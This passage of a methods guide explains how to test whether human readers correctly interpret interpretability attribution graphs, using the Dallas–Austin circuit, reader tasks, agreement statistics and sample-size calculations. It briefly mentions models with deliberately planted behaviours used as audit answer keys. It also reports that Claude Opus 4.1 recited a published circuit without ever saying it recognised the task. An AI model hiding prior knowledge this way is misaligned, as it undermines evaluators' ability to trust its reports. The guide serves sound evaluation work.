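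People don't always look at the detail when it is offered. Kleinberg and Marsh let participants choose, and the participants asked for the full diagram only 14 per cent of the time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they did not test this. In an audit, this approach would work only if the simple view gave the reader a reason to ask.

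The note on what pruning removed therefore has to be prominent, but it should sit beside the diagram and not add boxes to it, because two extra nodes did harm. It should begin with the share of influence left out and the most important omission, because people underestimate what a vague "other" category contains.

Even a clear warning may not reduce confidence by much. When some participants in Gehlbach and colleagues' study read the arguments they had missed, their average confidence fell only from 71 to 67 out of 100, and about two-thirds kept their original recommendation. Before signing the report, an auditor should therefore have to open the strongest omitted route and write down why it does not change the conclusion.

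## Testing a diagram on readers

No published study appears to have tested how accurately people read attribution graphs, so anyone who plans to base a judgement on one should test it on readers first. Medicine leaflets are a useful precedent. European law requires drug companies to consult patients on whether the leaflet in the pack is clear and easy to use. One way to do this, described in a European guideline published by AKPPM (2025), Kosovo's medicines agency, is to show the leaflet to a group of readers and check whether they take the right messages from it. Companies have to test the leaflet exactly as they will supply it, including its colours and paper. Likewise, if an auditor will get an interactive graph with a note about what pruning removed, the test readers should get both.

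In a real audit, nobody yet knows the answer to the main question, so the tester needs two kinds of evidence. Cases with known answers can show whether people read this type of diagram correctly. To test the audited diagram itself, the tester can run some interventions, withhold the results and ask readers to predict them.

A company can sometimes cite a test of a similar leaflet instead of running a full new test, and an auditor could similarly reuse a tested diagram design. But in *User test*, a presentation from Sweden's Medical Products Agency, Sherwood is sceptical of companies that combine three or more earlier tests, because the tested parts still have to work together.

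### Four tasks for readers

Barez and colleagues propose four tasks for measuring whether an explanation helps people. The Dallas versions below are adaptations.

| Task | What readers do | Dallas version | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict what the model will do in a case they have not seen | Say what the model will write if someone suppresses the Texas features | Accuracy with and without the diagram |
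| Identification | Find the cause of a wrong output | Explain why the model answered "Houston" on a reworded prompt | Accuracy and time |
| Intervention | Propose a repair | Name the features to suppress so that the model answers "Austin" | Share of repairs that work |
| Agreement | Interpret the same diagram separately | Say which route decided the answer | Agreement between readers |

The tester should pick tasks that match the auditor's question. If the question is about an intermediate step, for example, the tester can ask readers to predict what happens when that step is removed, since a reader who understands the step should be able to tell.

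The score for prediction is

utility = accuracy with the diagram − accuracy without it

so a diagram that 80 per cent of people read correctly has no utility if 80 per cent would have given the same answer without it.

In the intervention task, readers should get one attempt and explain their choice before they see the result. Otherwise they can find a repair by trial and error, as one participant did in Labarta and colleagues' steering study.

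Agreement needs a correction for chance, and Cohen's kappa is the usual one. Suppose two auditors look at 20 diagrams and decide whether the model used an intermediate step. Each says yes 14 times, and they agree on 16 diagrams, or 80 per cent. Two people who said yes 70 per cent of the time at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent, so

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement does not make the readers right, because a tidy but false schematic could mislead them all in the same way.

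### Getting the correct answers

The answers should come from the model, because an answer key based on the diagram would repeat the diagram's mistakes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran interventions on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could supply a key:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What will the model write if someone suppresses the "Dallas" features? | The capital of another state |
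| What if someone suppresses the "say a capital" features? | Something other than a capital |
| What if someone replaces the Texas features with California ones? | "Sacramento" |
| If someone suppresses the "capital" features, which group stays about as active, Texas or "say a capital"? | Texas |

The third question is poor because most people would guess "Sacramento" without a diagram. The fourth is weak because it asks about other features instead of the model's answer. The method Lindsey and colleagues used guarantees that direct effects on features in layers before the end of the intervention will match the graph. A correct answer about those features therefore shows that someone can read the graph, but not that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important validation.

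They also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects. A tester should require the same order, because otherwise the diagram's maker could adjust the labels and groups to fit the results.

Models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, are another source of answers. They suit the identification task because the researchers know what fault they trained into the model. But the researchers don't know which features produce the fault, so these models can't provide an answer key for questions about routes.

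*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) provides 84 small circuits in which the role of every part is known. The circuits come from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, and the models were trained to follow the structure of those programs. Because the roles are known, the circuits are good for checking whether people label parts correctly. But they average about two parts each and have at most ten, so they can't be used to test whether people can find a route through 50 nodes.

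Some tasks produce written answers, which someone has to grade. Khan and colleagues scored descriptions 0 for incorrect, 1 for partly correct and 2 for correct. Two people graded 68 descriptions without knowing which AI system had written each one, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83. When the graders disagreed, the researchers kept the lower score because they considered accepting a false claim about a mechanism more harmful than undervaluing an incomplete one, and the same priority applies in an audit.

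### Questions the diagram cannot answer

The test should include some questions whose correct answer is "The diagram does not show this." For example, a standard graph of the Dallas prompt alone doesn't show why the model attended to "Dallas" from the last word, or whether it would use the same steps for a country's capital, so a tester could ask about either.

According to *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023), the chart-reading test CALVI includes trick questions about misleading charts and uses only these to estimate how well someone detects misinformation. A diagram test should also separately score the questions the diagram can't answer, because someone could have a good average score and still habitually read too much into the diagram.

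Questions that seem like tricks can make readers doubt their own answers. This happened to one participant in *Testing the Test* (2024), which examined how experts in other fields handled a chart-reading test. The tester should therefore tell readers in advance that the diagram can't answer every question, and offer "The diagram does not show this" as an option each time. If that option is correct for two questions out of eight, someone who always chooses it will score only 25 per cent.

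Two versions of a diagram may need different answer keys. If a schematic omits the direct edge from "Dallas" to the output, its readers can't be blamed for missing it, but their conclusion will still be incomplete. The tester should record incompleteness separately by asking readers to list every cause they found and counting as missed any cause that interventions confirmed but the reader didn't list, even if the diagram omitted it.

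### When the answer key is wrong or already known

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes four main problems that arose when researchers scored AI systems against published explanations of circuits. All four can also affect tests on people.

**The answer key may be incomplete.** One example is the "previous-token head" that often attended elsewhere. In another, a published analysis described a large group of attention heads as fetching the correct object from a sentence about boxes, but the AI systems found that several of the heads did not do this consistently. A human reader who noticed something similar would be correct but marked wrong, so when a careful reader disagrees with the key, the tester should run an intervention before grading the answer.

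**The evaluator may already have seen the answer.** Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the published circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", including the locations of individual heads. While analysing that circuit, it never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes, so its answers gave little sign of what it remembered. The model that graded the answers also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Human researchers have read the same papers, so tests for them also need unpublished prompts.

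**The answer may be easy to guess.** On the task about boxes, Claude could propose an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. People can guess too, and including a group with no diagram shows how well they do by guessing alone.

**A right answer may come from bad reasoning.** The scoring compared only final explanations, so a system earned no extra credit for designing experiments and revising its ideas instead of answering in a single pass. In a test on people, readers should mark the nodes and edges that support each answer, so that the tester can count how many found the right evidence as well as the right answer.

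The researchers also checked whether the AI systems relied on the evidence by mixing in scrambled results. Performance barely fell until the evidence was more than 70 per cent noise, then dropped sharply. To check human readers in a similar way, the tester could give a few of them the false diagram suggested earlier for AI assistants, a Dallas graph without its Texas route. Since mild scrambling had little effect on the AI systems, the tester should remove the whole route rather than weaken it. The tester should tell these readers about the false diagram afterwards and leave their answers out of the main result.

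### Running the comparison

Test readers should resemble the people who will use the diagram, and none of them should have helped to make it. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other fields, and vice versa. If lawyers will read the audit, a test on machine-learning students is weak evidence that the lawyers will understand the diagram. When users have mixed backgrounds, the tester should record each reader's experience and balance it across the test groups.

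The test needs at least three groups of readers: one for each of two versions of the diagram, and one that sees only the prompt and the model's answer. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. Each reader should see only one version of a given graph, because what they learn from one would help them with the other. The group without a diagram skips the questions about what the diagram omits, so the comparison with that group excludes those questions.

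A pilot with two or three people can reveal questions that are far too easy or too hard. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, then predicted again after reading the model's own explanation. When their first predictions were almost all correct, there was little room for the explanation to improve them. Some persuasive explanations distracted people because they were irrelevant to what the model would do next.

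Sherwood advises against yes-or-no questions and recommends wording questions differently from the leaflet. "Does Texas promote 'say Austin'?" breaks both rules, so readers can answer it by matching its words to an arrow without understanding the arrow. To answer "What would the model write if it did not represent the state?", they have to work out what the arrow means.

The tester should record whether each answer was correct, how long it took, how confident the reader was, and which causes the reader missed. The tester should also report the number of nodes and edges in each version of the diagram. Only 87 of the 152 graph-reading studies that Yoghourdjian and colleagues surveyed gave the number of edges.

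### An example with two Dallas diagrams

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an auditor has a seven-box schematic of the Dallas circuit and a 42-feature diagram with the main routes highlighted. The auditor wants to be able to detect a difference between 60 per cent accuracy with the schematic and 80 per cent with the larger diagram.

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

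n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04 = 78.5

so each version needs 79 readers if everyone answers one question.

Asking each reader eight questions reduces this number, but not to an eighth, because a person who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right. The usual correction multiplies the number of answers by

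design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of answers per reader and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's answers are. With eight questions and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Each version then needs 78.5 × 2.4 = 188 answers, or 24 readers. Three groups would take 72 people.

Detecting smaller differences requires many more readers. Detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent would take 354 readers per version if each answered one question, or about 106 if each answered eight. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and using a pilot to estimate how much answers vary but not how large the difference will be.

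If the test goes as expected, the 24 readers of each version will give 192 answers and rate their confidence as 20 per cent (a guess among five options), 60 per cent or 90 per cent.

| Stated confidence | Schematic: correct answers | Larger diagram: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 60% | 35 of 62 (56%) | 48 of 70 (69%) |
| 90% | 75 of 110 (68%) | 102 of 110 (93%) |
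| All answers | 115 of 192 (60%) | 154 of 192 (80%) |

Readers' average confidence was 73 per cent with the schematic and 75 per cent with the larger diagram, so a survey of confidence would hardly distinguish the two. But readers who were 90 per cent sure were wrong 35 times with the schematic and eight times with the larger diagram.

This result would favour the larger diagram, but how much better it is would remain uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 6 to 34 points after allowing for the design effect. The result also applies only to these eight questions about one graph. The tester would need several graphs to draw conclusions about Dallas-type diagrams in general, and Patel and colleagues' automatic labelling makes more of them easy to produce.

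### A cheaper test with five readers

Many audits can't recruit 72 people. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, argues for small tests of websites, based on a formula for the share of usability problems that *n* people will reveal:

share found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

In the projects Nielsen studied, one person revealed 31 per cent of a design's problems on average. At that rate, five people would reveal 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84 per cent of them. Nielsen recommends fixing these problems and testing again with five new people, because a redesign can fail to fix them or introduce new ones.

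The result depends heavily on which five people take part. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a test with 60 users, from which the researchers drew random groups. Some groups of five found 99 per cent of the problems, while others found only 55 per cent. The worst group of ten found 80 per cent. Five readers have only a 41 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one reader in ten (1 − 0.9⁵).

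Testing a circuit diagram on five readers can show that people overlook the minus signs, misunderstand a label or never open the note on omissions. The tester should ask readers to think aloud while they answer questions with known answers, because otherwise someone who confidently misreads the diagram can seem to understand it.

Five readers are too few to show that people can read a diagram accurately enough. If only 60 per cent of all readers would answer a question correctly, at least four out of five will get it right in about a third of tests. Even if all five are right, the true error rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A small test can therefore help auditors improve a diagram or decide to reject it, but the audit should not cite it as proof that people can read the diagram.

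### Acceptance checklist

Any pass mark is partly arbitrary, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Sherwood describes an Australian rule that 90 per cent of a leaflet's readers should find the relevant information and 90 per cent of those should understand it, or 81 per cent overall. If a diagram were tested on 20 readers under this rule, at least 17 would have to answer a question correctly. A diagram that 60 per cent of people read correctly would pass about 2 per cent of the time, and one that 90 per cent read correctly would pass 87 per cent of the time.

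An auditor could accept a diagram if all of these are true:

- The tester fixed the questions, answers and pass marks before the first reader started.
- The answers came from changes in the model's output or from planted behaviours.
- The readers resembled the intended users, had not made the diagram and saw its final version.
- At least 17 of 20 readers correctly answered the question on which the judgement depends, and marked the right evidence.
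- At least 17 of 20 recognised what the diagram does not show.
- Readers with the diagram did better than readers without it, by a margin set in advance.
- About 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence were correct.
- Most readers found every confirmed cause that could change the judgement.

If the diagram fails on any point, its maker should correct it and the tester should try it on new readers.
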